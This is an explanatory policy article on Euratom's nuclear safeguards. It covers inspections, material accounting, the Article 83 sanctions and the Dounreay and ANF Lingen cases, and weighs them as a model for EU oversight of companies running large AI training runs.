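# Euratom's powers of inspection and administration as a model for EU control of AI

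## What Euratom is and why it is compared with control of AI

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, is an international organisation for civil nuclear energy. Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed its founding treaty in Rome on 25 March 1957, the same day as the treaty for the European Economic Community, which later grew into the European Union. The Euratom Treaty entered into force on 1 January 1958. It gives the European Commission, the EU's executive body, unusual powers over nuclear companies. The Commission can send its own inspectors into a plant, punish an operator that breaks the rules, and place the company under an administrator, appointed jointly with the member state, for up to four months.

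The Euratom treaty lets a common European institution inspect and discipline companies that handle uranium and plutonium. Euratom is compared with control of AI because a similar treaty might let that institution do the same to companies that use the computing power needed for the most capable AI systems.

### The Community and its institutions

Euratom's powers of control come from a treaty written to promote the nuclear industry. Article 1 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) gives Euratom the task of creating the conditions for "the speedy establishment and growth of nuclear industries". Article 2 breaks this task into eight duties, including research, safety standards, investment, a regular supply of fuel and a common market in nuclear equipment. Only one, in Article 2(e), is to make certain that nuclear materials are used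 only for their intended purposes.

All 27 EU countries belong to Euratom, according to Chronicle.lu's guide to European institutions in Luxembourg. The United Kingdom left Euratom when it left the EU. But Euratom is legally separate from the EU and has its own legal personality, so it can own property, sign agreements and go to court in its own name. Under Article 106a of the Euratom Treaty, the EU's general treaties may not derogate from that treaty. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the Commission, explains in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026) that the Euratom Treaty therefore prevails as the more specialised law, and the EU treaties may fill in where it has no rule of its own.

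The Euratom Treaty has no end date, whereas the European Coal and Steel Community, which the same six states had set up in 1951, had a fixed term and ended in 2002. *The Splendid Durability of the Provisional* (Handrlica, 2018) finds that Euratom's key powers have remained almost unchanged since 1958.

Euratom at first had its own Commission and Council. A merger in 1967 joined them to those of the other Communities. Today Euratom acts through the EU's institutions, three of which matter for control over companies.

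- The Commission does the daily work. Its energy department runs the inspections, and the Commission decides on sanctions.
- The Council, in which ministers of the member states sit, approves the main rules. The Commission's regulation on the records that companies must keep, for example, needs the Council's approval. To change the inspection procedures, or to create a power that the treaty lacks but its objectives require, the Council must be unanimous.
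- The Court of Justice settles disputes. It can order an inspection that someone has resisted, and it hears cases against member states that fail in their duties. Over sanctions on companies it has what the treaty calls unlimited jurisdiction, which lets the judges change a penalty as well as annul it.

The European Parliament decides most EU laws together with the Council, but under the Euratom Treaty the Council need only consult it. Anyone who wanted to copy Euratom for AI would have to decide whether to limit Parliament's role in the same way.

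### Supranational power

A supranational power is one that a common institution exercises directly over companies and people, without a new decision by each member state. Most treaties, by contrast, bind only the states that sign them.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the worldwide nuclear inspectorate, works in the more usual way, through governments. A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty must negotiate an agreement with the IAEA and ensure that the plants on its territory comply. If a plant operator withholds its records, the IAEA has no authority to punish the operator, so it takes the matter up with the government. Its Board of Governors can call on the state to act. If the state does not, the Board can report it to the IAEA's other members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly, and can cut off technical assistance. No court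 has jurisdiction over disagreements about what an agreement means. The agreements provide for arbitration, but according to Mildenstein no one has yet brought a case to an arbitration panel.

Under Euratom, a nuclear operator must send its records to the Commission. It must tell its own government what it sends, but the government has no right to intervene, and the Commission can penalise the operator directly. The Court of Justice ruled in 1978 that safeguards (the declarations, records and inspections that show whether nuclear material goes to its declared use) no longer fall within the member states' national sovereignty. Kilb (2015), in *Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)*, finds only one parallel for the Commission's powers, in EU competition law, under which the Commission investigates and fines companies for cartels.

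Kilb worked for Euratom and Mildenstein works for the Commission, so both describe the system from the inside. The text of the treaty supports them on the legal point, but it also shows where the Commission still depends on the states. Before an inspector's first assignment in a country, the Commission must consult that country's government, which may also send its own officials with the inspector. If a company refuses entry, national authorities must get the inspectors in, by force if necessary. They also enforce the sanctions the Commission decides on, and the Commission needs the state's agreement to choose an administrator for a company.

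Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) compiled a dataset of inspection treaties and distinguished three models: states inspect each other, the treaty creates a new inspectorate, or the parties use the inspectors of an existing organisation. The first model is the most common, and 95% of bilateral treaties use it. Euratom in 1958 fits the second model because its treaty created a new Commission with its own inspectors. An AI treaty that gave inspections to today's Commission would be closer to the third.

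The treaty's term "undertaking" determines whom these powers reach. The consolidated treaty defines it as any company or institution, public or private, that carries on at least part of its activities in the member states within the field that the relevant chapter covers. A state laboratory can therefore be an undertaking. The definition does not depend on nationality or the location of headquarters, so an American firm that runs a fuel plant in Germany is an undertaking for what it does there.

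"Nuclear material" is shorthand for three classes of substance:

- ores, from which processing can yield uranium or thorium;
- source materials, chiefly natural uranium, uranium with less than the natural share of the isotope uranium-235, and thorium;
- special fissile materials, chiefly plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium.

Uranium counts as enriched if the ratio of its combined uranium-235 and uranium-233 to its uranium-238 is higher than the natural ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238. A laboratory can check this by measuring a sample. The Council can add other fissile substances to the list by qualified majority, a weighted vote in which no single state has a veto.

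### Training runs and compute

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A training run sets these parameters. Computers pass a batch of data through the model, measure how far the output is from the target, adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. Training the largest models takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips in a data centre.

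Compute is the computing power that this work uses, and the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. The total number of FLOP gives the size of a training run. FLOP per second, which looks confusingly similar, gives the speed of the chips. For the main phase of training, engineers use a rule of thumb:

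training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On 20,000 chips that each sustain 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the run would take about two weeks. It would exceed the threshold in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Compute still matters after training, because the finished model uses more of it for every answer it gives.

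Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defines frontier models as those that are the largest yet in training compute and may pose significant risks to national security. Most frontier developers are American. *Europe should build AI*, a Semafor opinion piece from July 2026, describes the French firm Mistral as the only European company near the frontier.

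Compute is easier to control than the data and methods a model also depends on, because data and methods are information and can easily be copied. So can a finished model, which is a file. Chips are physical objects, and a large training run needs a great many of them in working order, along with buildings and electricity. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes frontier development's dependence on "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure" as an advantage for governance. Controlling compute would also allow an authority that knew of a planned training run to refuse it before the dangerous model existed, whereas a ban on a finished model would have to be enforced against its copies.

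All of this assumes that a model's capability depends on the compute used to train it. The same paper openly assumes that models will keep improving reliably as developers train them on more compute and data. If someone could build a dangerous model with a small training run, a regime that monitored only large runs would miss it.

### From the IAEA to Euratom

Calls for limits on AI have grown in 2026. In June, Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argued for an international ban on AI vastly more capable than humans, saying that no technical method in sight would keep such systems under human control. On 1 December, Euronews' *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* reported that two leading developers wanted limits themselves. The same day, Hungary's technology minister urged the EU to initiate an international agreement, according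 to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which relays a Politico report.

People who try to design such an agreement often begin with nuclear institutions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews research that uses nuclear governance as a model for AI, alongside precedents as different as civil aviation and climate science. A popular model is the IAEA, whose inspectors rely on material accountancy. They measure and track all the nuclear material in a country, and an AI inspectorate might try to do the same with compute. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that the IAEA cannot itself enforce export controls on nuclear goods, which are run by states and groups of states, and that an equivalent body for compute would also depend on coordinated action by governments.

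Here Euratom looks more promising than the IAEA, at least within Europe. Its inspectorate belongs to an institution that can also penalise the company. The argument for using it as a model for AI needs four premises:

1. Euratom's powers are real, and they have worked.
2. Compute is enough like nuclear material for the same methods of control to serve.
3. EU law can create such powers for AI.
4. Governments would agree to them.

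The premises are independent, and each needs its own kind of evidence. The first is historical and hard to establish. The Commission has detected no major diversion of nuclear material since 1958, and Kilb credits its powers for this, but the record can also mean that nobody tried or that someone succeeded unnoticed. The second premise depends on chips, data centres and what an inspector could measure in them. Lawyers can settle most of the third by reading the EU treaties, but that would not settle the fourth, because governments may not want to create a power even if the law allows it.

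The comparison can also hold for only some parts of the regime. Euratom combines record-keeping, inspection, sanctions, control of supply and common ownership of plutonium and enriched uranium, and a treaty on AI need not adopt all of them. For example, inspectors might be able to check a data centre much as they check a fuel plant, even if no government would accept the Community owning the chips.

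## Checking that nuclear material is put to its declared use

Chapter 7 of the Euratom Treaty sets out the safeguards rules. Article 77 requires the Commission to check that nuclear material is put to its declared use. Articles 78 and 79 cover what operators must declare and record, and Articles 81 and 82 cover the inspectors who compare those records with the material in the plant.

### What counts as diversion

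Article 77(a) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* requires the Commission to satisfy itself that nobody diverts nuclear materials "from their intended uses as declared by the users". Diverting material therefore means using it for something other than its declared use. A company that declares uranium as reactor fuel and then uses it in an undeclared experiment has diverted it, even if the experiment is harmless.

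Checking declared use is different from banning weapons. Södersten (2019), in *The Changing Landscape of Non-proliferation and the EU*, a legal study for Sweden's radiation safety authority, notes that the Euratom Treaty never contained a ban on weapons, although the negotiators had clearly discussed one. Article 84 forbids the Commission to discriminate between uses when it applies safeguards, and exempts material in military processing or storage. France can therefore have nuclear weapons and be a full member. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, states without nuclear weapons undertake not to make or acquire them, and the IAEA verifies that they do not turn nuclear material into weapons.

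The check's narrow scope simplifies the Commission's work, because an inspector compares a declaration with the facts and does not have to judge whether the use is dangerous. But if an operator openly declares a harmful purpose and keeps to it, the Commission has no ground to object under Article 77(a). A version of this article for AI would have the same gap, since a developer that truthfully declared a dangerous training run would have complied.

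Article 77(b) also requires the Commission to make sure that European companies respect any restrictions on use that the Community agreed to when buying nuclear material from abroad. Operators label restricted material with an obligation code in their accounts. Uranium from different suppliers is often mixed, and nobody can then tell one supplier's atoms from another's, so operators assign the code in proportion. If 30% of the uranium going into a mixture is under a supplier's restriction, 30% of the product is too.

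### Describing the plant before the material arrives

Inspectors need to know how a plant works to tell where material might leave it unnoticed. Article 78 therefore obliges anyone who sets up or operates an installation for nuclear material to declare its basic technical characteristics to the Commission. According to the UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Factsheet Euratom Safeguards Inspections*, the declaration describes the plant's operations and how the operator accounts for its nuclear material.

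The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) sets out the details and binds operators directly. Its questionnaire for reactors has 59 items, including the floor plan, the routes that fresh and spent fuel take through the building, the number and enrichment of the fuel assemblies, the accuracy of the measuring equipment, and the places where inspectors could install seals, cameras and lasers.

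The operator of a new reactor, fuel factory or similar large installation must send a preliminary declaration as soon as it has settled the main design options. The complete declaration is due at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives. If the operator later wants to change the purpose or layout of the plant, it must tell the Commission at least 20 days before the work begins. For smaller changes it has until 30 days after the work ends.

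Most of these duties are only to inform the Commission. Article 78 requires its approval in one case, for the techniques used to chemically process irradiated material, which separates plutonium from spent fuel.

The Commission uses the declaration to write rules for the individual plant, called the "particular safeguard provisions". For a large installation, they take the form of a decision addressed to the operator, and the Commission must first consult the operator and the member state closely. The provisions divide the plant into areas for accounting, set the points at which the operator measures material and how often it must take stock, and list the plant's essential equipment. The use of seals and cameras depends on arrangements agreed with the operator. The Commission also reimburses the operator for special services under a cost agreement, but without any profit.

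Where someone outside the Community controls an installation, its local management must fulfil these duties.

### Keeping account of the material

Article 79 requires operators to keep and produce records that "permit accounting" for nuclear material. Operators account for material by material balance area, a part of a plant drawn so that the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves it and take stock of what is inside. Dounreay, a nuclear site in northern Scotland, had eight such areas in 1999, according to a minister's answer in the UK Parliament (Hansard, 1999).

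The operator keeps accounts for each area, much like those of a warehouse, recording every batch that arrives, leaves or changes, with its weight in grams. It keeps separate figures for depleted uranium, natural uranium, uranium enriched to less than 20%, uranium enriched to 20% or more, plutonium and thorium. The operator normally sends the Commission a report of the changes within 15 days of the end of each month, even if nothing has moved.

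Records alone cannot show that the material is still there, so the operator must take a physical inventory every calendar year, no more than 14 months after the last one, unless the plant's own provisions set a different schedule. The operator counts or measures all the nuclear material in the area and reports the result within 30 days. The Commission gets at least 40 days' notice of the programme for this work, so it can plan its inspections accordingly.

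The operator then compares the measured stock with the stock in the books:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + increases − decreases − measured closing stock

The first three terms together give the book inventory. The regulation defines material unaccounted for as the difference between the two inventories but does not specify the order of subtraction. In the order used here, a positive result means the operator found less material than the books show.

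Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 500.0 kg of uranium, receives 120.0 kg and ships 130.0 kg, so its books show 490.0 kg. At the physical inventory, staff find 489.2 kg. The material unaccounted for is therefore 490.0 − 489.2 = 0.8 kg.

That 0.8 kg may be only measurement error, because every term in the formula is measured imperfectly. Suppose the typical error (the standard deviation) is 0.3 kg for each of the two stocks and 0.2 kg each for the receipts and the shipments. If the errors are independent, they combine to √(0.3² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.3²), or about 0.5 kg. A gap of at least 0.8 kg in either direction would then occur by chance about 12% of the time. An inspector would ask questions about it but could not conclude that anyone had taken uranium. A result of zero would not rule out theft either, because a measurement error in the opposite direction could cancel out the loss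 of half a kilogram.

Random errors partly cancel out over many measurements, but systematic errors accumulate. If a factory's scale reads 0.1% too low whenever it ships uranium, 10 kg will be unaccounted for after 10,000 kg have been shipped. The regulation therefore requires operators to estimate both kinds of error. Plants that handle material in bulk must also test whether the final balance is acceptable given those errors.

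Nuclear material is easier to account for when it comes in items. An inspector can identify and count fuel assemblies, whereas powders and liquids have to be weighed, sampled and analysed, and some of the uranium sticks to pipes and tanks. In a reactor, the fuel changes as uranium is consumed and plutonium forms. Operators report calculated figures for these changes, so the accounts for plutonium in spent fuel begin with a calculation.

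Because a gram of plutonium matters more than a gram of natural uranium, the regulation compares them using a unit called the effective kilogram. For plutonium, this is the weight in kilograms. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, it is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment expressed as a decimal. One effective kilogram is therefore 1 kg of plutonium, 400 kg of uranium enriched to 5% (400 × 0.05² = 1), or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, which has a fixed factor of 0.0001. Sites that hold no more than one effective kilogram have lighter duties. An operator must give advance notice of an export if the consignment exceeds one effective kilogram, or if its shipments to the same country may exceed that amount within 12 months.

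### Dounreay, 1991–92

In 1991 the nuclear material accounts failed at a Dounreay plant where the UK Atomic Energy Authority recovered uranium from the ash, scrap and other residues of fuel manufacture. These residues are hard to account for because their composition varies and the operator may not know exactly what is in them. The plant had started operating in September 1990 after a rebuild.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 4 March 1992* (1992) reports that, after a physical inventory in March 1991, Euratom inspectors told the operator about shortcomings in its accounts, in particular unrecorded transfers of material. The operator modified the plant in August in response, but the unrecorded transfers continued and the inspectors complained again. By then the operator had its own doubts, and it postponed the next inventory to November so that it could wash out the plant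 first.

The Commission called the amount of uranium unaccounted for in the November inventory unacceptably high. On 4 December the operator stopped the plant and set up an inquiry. In January the energy secretary, John Wakeham, gave Parliament the figures (Hansard, 1992). The original discrepancy was 11 kg of uranium-235, nearly all of it in highly enriched uranium. The inquiry reduced this to about 3 kg by counting uranium that had left in liquid waste, reassessing the solid waste and measuring more carefully what remained inside the plant. A second physical inventory, completed on 3 February after a complete wash-out, also showed a much smaller discrepancy.

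Each cause that the inspectors identified or confirmed affects a term in the formula and can make uranium appear to be missing without any theft. Staff had left material out of the November inventory and had not measured the uranium in the solvent, the tanks and the dissolvers, so the recorded closing stock was too small. They had not declared some transfers to the waste plant, so the recorded decreases were too small. Suppliers may have overstated a small part of what they sent, which would have made the recorded increases too large.

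The Commission decided that the remaining discrepancy did not differ significantly from zero. It found no intent behind the failures and said that a diversion "cannot be stated". But the accounts had not complied with the rules, so the Commission gave the operator a warning, the mildest sanction in Article 83.

A finding that a discrepancy does not differ significantly from zero does not prove that no uranium went missing. It means that measurement error could explain the discrepancy, and the worse the measurements are, the larger the discrepancy that error could explain. Poor accounts therefore cause false alarms and make a real diversion harder to establish. Some of the uranium had in fact left the plant in liquid waste that the accounts did not include.

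Critics thought the Commission had been too lenient. Statewatch's *Dounreay's 'lost' Uranium* lists inadequate training, commercial pressure on managers and a design fault that let liquid escape, and criticises the Commission for taking "the minimum action possible". The campaign group NENIG put the loss at 13.9 kg of highly enriched uranium and reported that 3 kg had gone into the North Sea. The 13.9 kg may be the same discrepancy the minister reported, because he counted only the uranium-235.

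The inspectors had noticed the bad bookkeeping in March, eight months before anyone knew how large the gap was. This counts in the system's favour, but the plant kept running in the meantime, and the operator's own inventory revealed the size of the problem. According to Hansard, the presence of Euratom inspectors at Dounreay was "essentially continual" by 1999.

Much the same happened at Sellafield, the large English reprocessing site. In February 2005 inspectors found nearly 30 kg of plutonium unaccounted for, according to the environmental news site edie. The Commission later issued a warning about the site's accounting and reporting, but did not find that any material had been lost or diverted.

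### How an inspection works

Inspectors check the operator's records and can look at the material for themselves. Article 81 sets out their access.

1. The Commission's consultation with a state before an inspector's first assignment there covers all the inspector's later ones. The treaty does not mention consent.
2. The inspector presents a document that proves his or her authority. This gives access "at all times" to all places and data, and to everyone whose job involves the materials, equipment or installations under safeguards.
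3. Any national officials who come along must not delay or obstruct the inspector.
4. If someone opposes the inspection, the Commission must apply to the President of the Court of Justice for an order to carry it out by compulsion. The President has three days to decide.
5. If delay would be dangerous, the Commission can issue a written order itself. It must then submit the order to the President without delay for approval after the fact.
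6. Once there is an order, the national authorities must make sure that the inspectors get into the places it names.

The inspectors have access only as far as safeguards require, so they could not, for instance, use a visit to look into a company's taxes. The Commission has no police of its own, so if national authorities failed to get its inspectors in, the Commission would have to take the state to court.

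Under Article 82, inspectors report any infringement to the Commission, which can order the member state to end it by a deadline and must inform the Council. The treaty calls this order a "directive", but it addresses one state and has little in common with the directives that make general EU law. If the state misses the deadline, the Commission or any other member state concerned can go straight to the Court of Justice. In ordinary EU infringement cases, the Commission must first deliver a reasoned opinion and let the state reply. Södersten explains this shortcut by the founders' view that safeguards were urgent.

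### Differences from IAEA and competition inspections

IAEA inspectors do similar technical work, but they check the state's compliance, whereas Euratom's inspectors check the company's.

Sweden's radiation safety authority must be present whenever the IAEA inspects a Swedish plant, but it decides case by case whether to attend Euratom inspections. According to Södersten, Sweden regards IAEA inspectors as foreign and Euratom inspectors as part of its own national system.

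Inspectors' nationality mattered a great deal when Euratom and the IAEA first had to work together. Euratom inspectors may serve in their home countries, which Södersten says is impossible in the IAEA. During the Cold War, some Euratom states did not want IAEA inspectors in their plants, especially Soviet ones. They wanted to keep their regional system, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty by then required them to accept IAEA safeguards.

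In 1973, Euratom and its states without nuclear weapons concluded an agreement with the IAEA, which entered into force in 1977. Under the agreement, Euratom continued to inspect, while IAEA inspectors observed or took part. The two were supposed to avoid unnecessary duplication but still duplicated a good deal of work, so in 1992 they agreed on a "New Partnership Approach". The Commission now collects the operators' accounts and passes the information on to the IAEA, whose inspectors join some Euratom inspections. The IAEA insisted that it was not delegating its task and would draw its own conclusions.

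Neither system can detect unrecorded material through accounting. After the Gulf War, it came to light that Iraq had pursued a weapons programme despite its comprehensive agreement with the IAEA, mainly with undeclared material at undeclared sites. In 1997 the IAEA responded with a model for additional agreements that let inspectors visit at as little as two hours' notice and collect environmental samples. The Euratom states signed in 1998, and their version took effect in 2004. Article 81 may well entitle a Euratom inspector to enter an undeclared site that holds nuclear material, but the inspector must first have a reason to look there.

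Södersten doubts that Europe needs two inspectorates when the risk of proliferation there is so small, and concludes that the IAEA has won its long struggle for power with Euratom. That conclusion fits the member states without nuclear weapons better than it fits France. The IAEA's agreements with nuclear-weapon states leave out facilities that matter for national security, and the Commission sends it reports only on designated French facilities, whereas Euratom covers all civil nuclear material in France.

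When the Commission inspects companies under EU competition law, it is investigating suspected infringements. Euratom inspectors need no such suspicion and can visit a plant with a perfect record simply because it holds nuclear material. Södersten therefore considers the Commission's investigative power stronger under Euratom. This power is essential for detecting diversion, because inspectors who had to suspect something first would mostly visit plants whose records already showed a problem.

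### The charge of self-inspection

Södersten cites the historian John Krige's 2015 article *Euratom and the IAEA: the problem of self-inspection* as a critique of the arrangement. The worry about self-inspection is that the states under inspection also control the inspectors, who might then overlook what their governments want to hide.

Some features of Euratom support doubts about its independence as an inspector. The member states, through the Council, must approve the regulation on record-keeping. Inspectors can work in their own countries. The Commission, which looks for violations, is also supposed to help the nuclear industry grow, so a scandal at a plant is awkward for the Commission too.

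Under Article 82, the Commission recruits the inspectors, and member states do not choose or send them. According to a British minister's answer in Hansard's *Euratom safeguards inspectors*, the inspectorate had 16 British members in 1989, all permanent Community civil servants recruited under the Community's normal staff rules. When an opposition MP asked what the government was doing to increase their number, the minister replied that any increase was for the Commission to propose. Although the UK Atomic Energy Authority was a state body, the Commission penalised it over Dounreay and published its failures there in detail. The Commission also still inspects civil plants in France, one of Euratom's most powerful members.

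Since 1977 the IAEA has been able to check Euratom's work in the states without nuclear weapons. The charge of "self-inspection" is strongest for the years before that, when Euratom had no such outside check. The term fits poorly today, because an international civil service inspects the companies and a second inspectorate checks its work. Euratom still both promotes the nuclear industry and polices it, and Article 81 does not address that conflict.

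### The size of the inspectorate

In 2014 Euratom had 161 inspectors, who carried out 1,234 inspections. Södersten took these figures from the Commission's latest public report at the time and noted that the number of inspections was slowly falling. A German legal handbook had reported roughly 200 inspectors and 2,000 inspections a year in 2003.

For comparison, the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement* counts 2,114 inspections worldwide in 2014. The two totals probably overlap, because the inspectorates make some visits together. Even so, Euratom's inspection effort and the quantity of material it safeguarded were large for one region. At the end of 2013, its safeguards covered 9,585 kg of highly enriched uranium and 854,911 kg of plutonium, including plutonium in irradiated fuel, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Euratom safeguards in 2013* (2014).

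The 2014 numbers may not reflect the present, because they date from before the United Kingdom left Euratom. Södersten reported that a substantial part of the safeguards budget went to just two reprocessing sites, La Hague in France and Sellafield in England, and Euratom is no longer responsible for Sellafield.

### The 2025 regulation

The Community adopted its first detailed rules on records in 1959 and replaced them in 1976 and 2005. Regulation 2025/974 is the fourth generation. An announcement by the European Commission (2025) lists the main changes:

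- Users of small amounts of nuclear material have fewer duties.
- Operators must consider safeguards earlier when they design, substantially modify or decommission complex installations. The preliminary declaration for new plants is part of this.
- There are questionnaires for types of installation that Europe expects to open soon, such as deep repositories for nuclear waste.
- Operators must send more of their information electronically.
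- Several definitions now match other nuclear legislation and international agreements more closely.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793* (2023) proposed extending the regulation to people who hold or trade items other than nuclear material, if an agreement with a supplier country applied to those items. The final regulation expressly excludes them, and its accounts still cover only material. An authority that wanted to account for compute would have to track machines instead.

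The revision was slow for what the Commission called a limited and targeted update. The Commission finished its evaluation of the old rules in 2022, after hearing from 85 operators and 23 national authorities. It proposed the new regulation in December 2023 and skipped a formal impact assessment and a public consultation, partly because the information was sensitive. The Council approved the text in February 2025 and the Commission adopted it on 26 May. Such a timetable is workable for nuclear plants, which run for decades, but several generations of AI models would be released and replaced in the same period.

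Most of the regulation has applied since 6 July 2025. The new questionnaires for installations and sites have applied since 16 December 2025, as have the forms for operators' activity programmes and for exchanging supplier obligations between batches of material. The new formats for the accounts, including the monthly reports and yearly inventories, apply from 16 October 2028, and operators use the 2005 formats until then.

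## Sanctions on companies and placing them under administration

If a company breaks the safeguards rules, the Commission decides how to punish it. Article 83 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* lists four sanctions, from the mildest to the harshest:

1. a warning;
2. the loss of special benefits, for example financial aid or technical help;
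3. placing the company under the administration of a person or board for at most four months;
4. the withdrawal of some or all of its source materials or special fissile materials.

A warning has no direct cost, and withdrawing benefits hurts only companies that receive them. Withdrawing nuclear material can close a business, because a fuel factory cannot operate without uranium. For a company that receives no benefits from the Community, administration is therefore the only sanction between a warning and the loss of its material.

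Article 83 does not provide for fines, the Commission's usual penalty under competition law. According to Muñoz's *The power of the European Commission to impose sanctions*, the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its yearly turnover for an illegal agreement with competitors or the abuse of a dominant position. The ceiling is 1% for offences such as refusing an inspection or breaking a seal. To make a company comply, the Commission can also charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with a yearly turnover of €2 billion, these ceilings come to €200 million, €20 million and about €274,000 a day. If the same company turned away a Euratom inspector, the Commission could get a court order for the inspection and impose one of Article 83's four sanctions, but it could not fine the company.

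A member state can still provide for fines in its own law, and Article 83 lets the Commission recommend laws that would make companies comply.

The Commission can punish companies directly only for breaches of the safeguards chapter. If a company breaks another part of the treaty, Article 145 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* requires the Commission to ask the member state to impose sanctions under national law. If the state misses the deadline, the Commission can ask the Court of Justice to rule that the company committed the infringement.

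### The state's agreement and the company's appeal

The Commission and the state with jurisdiction over the company must appoint the administrator "by common accord". The treaty sets no deadline for agreement and no procedure for resolving a deadlock. A government could therefore block the sanction by rejecting every candidate. Article 83 also obliges member states to ensure that sanctions are enforced, and the Commission might take an obstructive government to court on that basis. Even if it won, the case would probably take longer than the four months for which an administrator can serve.

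The need for agreement is more awkward when the state owns the company. To place the operator of Dounreay under administration, for example, the Commission would have needed the British government to agree on outsiders who could give orders to the government's own agency.

The Commission can withdraw material without the state's agreement, even though this is the most severe sanction. This may be because plutonium and enriched uranium belong to the Community, so the Commission would be taking back something the company only holds. An administrator, by contrast, exercises authority over people on the state's territory.

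If a company appeals to the Court of Justice against any of the four sanctions, the Commission cannot enforce the decision while the case is pending. Normally under the treaty, a decision stays in force during an appeal. The Commission or any member state concerned can, however, ask the Court to order immediate enforcement. Article 83 sets no time limit for the Court's decision, whereas a decision on ordering an inspection is due within three days.

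### ANF Lingen, 1990

In August 1990 the Commission placed a German company under administration because three boxes of enriched uranium had left the country by mistake. Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH (ANF Lingen) made nuclear fuel at Lingen in Lower Saxony. It regularly received uranium from its American parent company in Richland, Washington, and sent the empty containers back.

According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990), the mistake began on 8 May, when staff moved a pallet with two containers out of storage to remove one box of uranium pellets. Three other boxes remained inside. Someone then put the pallet outside, near the storage area for empty containers, and forgot about it.

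On 11 May another employee was preparing a shipment of 72 empty containers for Richland. He noticed that the containers on the pallet had labels warning of radioactive material, but because they were standing among the empties, he assumed they were empty too and replaced the labels with ones that said so. An ordinary haulage company drove the shipment to Luxembourg airport, and a cargo plane took it to Seattle the next day.

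The containers reached Richland on 15 May. Staff there found the uranium during a routine radiation check and told ANF Lingen, which had not noticed that it was missing. The seals showed that nobody could have removed anything from the boxes. ANF Lingen informed the Commission the next day.

The three boxes contained 49.84 kg, 49.86 kg and 47.29 kg of material, or about 147 kg in all. The uranium in the 49.84 kg box was enriched to 2.7% and the rest to 3.95%. If all the weights are for uranium oxide, which is about 88% uranium by weight, the amount of uranium-235 was:

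(49.84 × 0.88 × 0.027) + (97.15 × 0.88 × 0.0395) ≈ 4.6 kg

The Commission's decision mentions oxide only for the 49.84 kg box. If the other two weights are for uranium alone, the total rises to about 5.0 kg.

Either way, this was far too little for a bomb. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For low-enriched uranium, this is 75 kg of uranium-235, and the boxes held about 6% of that. The uranium would also have needed much more enrichment to be usable in a weapon.

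The boxes held only about 0.17 effective kilograms, the unit in which Euratom sets many of its thresholds. The general rules at the time required advance notice of an export only if it exceeded one effective kilogram or if the plant's particular safeguard provisions required notice. The Commission had laid down such provisions for ANF Lingen in 1985, and they covered smaller exports too. Without them, the company would have had no duty to announce this export, although its records would still have been wrong.

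### Why the Commission did not stop at a warning

The Commission found that ANF Lingen had failed to give notice of the export or record the change in its stock. The haulage company did not know what it was carrying, so it could not issue the receipt that inspectors use for cross-checks.

The European Commission accepted that nobody had acted on purpose. ANF Lingen's yearly inventory supported this, because the books and the measured stock differed by only about 0.1% of the stock. But the Commission considered the infringement serious. It attached particular importance to controlling exports and argued that someone could "very easily" enrich the uranium further, to levels of strategic value, although this would be easy only for someone with an enrichment plant.

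The Commission was most concerned that the mistake could happen again. It blamed a series of negligent acts in routine work, which led to an export because nobody made a second check. ANF Lingen regularly shipped containers and meant to continue. A warning would have left it to the company to correct its procedures, whereas an administrator could make sure it did. The Commission did not discuss whether withdrawing benefits would have been enough.

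ANF Lingen thought the problem was already solved. The Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990) records the company's account to the judges. The company said that it had also reported the export to Lower Saxony's environment ministry, whose officials had visited the plant on 29 May and ordered tighter security, and that it had complied at once. It said it had also decided to mark emptied boxes as "empty" and to check for radiation whenever staff loaded empty containers, the kind of check that had found the uranium at Richland.

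The company also had a good record. It had received more than 350 consignments from Richland since 1979 and had never made this mistake before. Both sides agreed that the uranium had never endangered staff or the environment.

The strongest point against ANF Lingen was that it had learned about the export from someone else. For a week, its own controls had not detected that three boxes of uranium were missing. The Court also emphasised this, and it was a reason to doubt that the company could repair its controls alone. The Commission chose the longest term the treaty allows, even though the company had promised new internal rules.

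### What the administrators could do

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 20 August 1990* (1990) appointed a board of three. Etienne Van der Stricht was in charge, with Pierre Bodry and Albano Moncada as his deputies. They took up their duties on 21 August.

Their task was to check the company's internal rules on safeguards, amend them if necessary, and supervise how staff applied them. For this, the Commission gave them:

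- access to all documents and offices;
- the power to give the management or staff "any instructions whatsoever";
- the right to bring in outside help.

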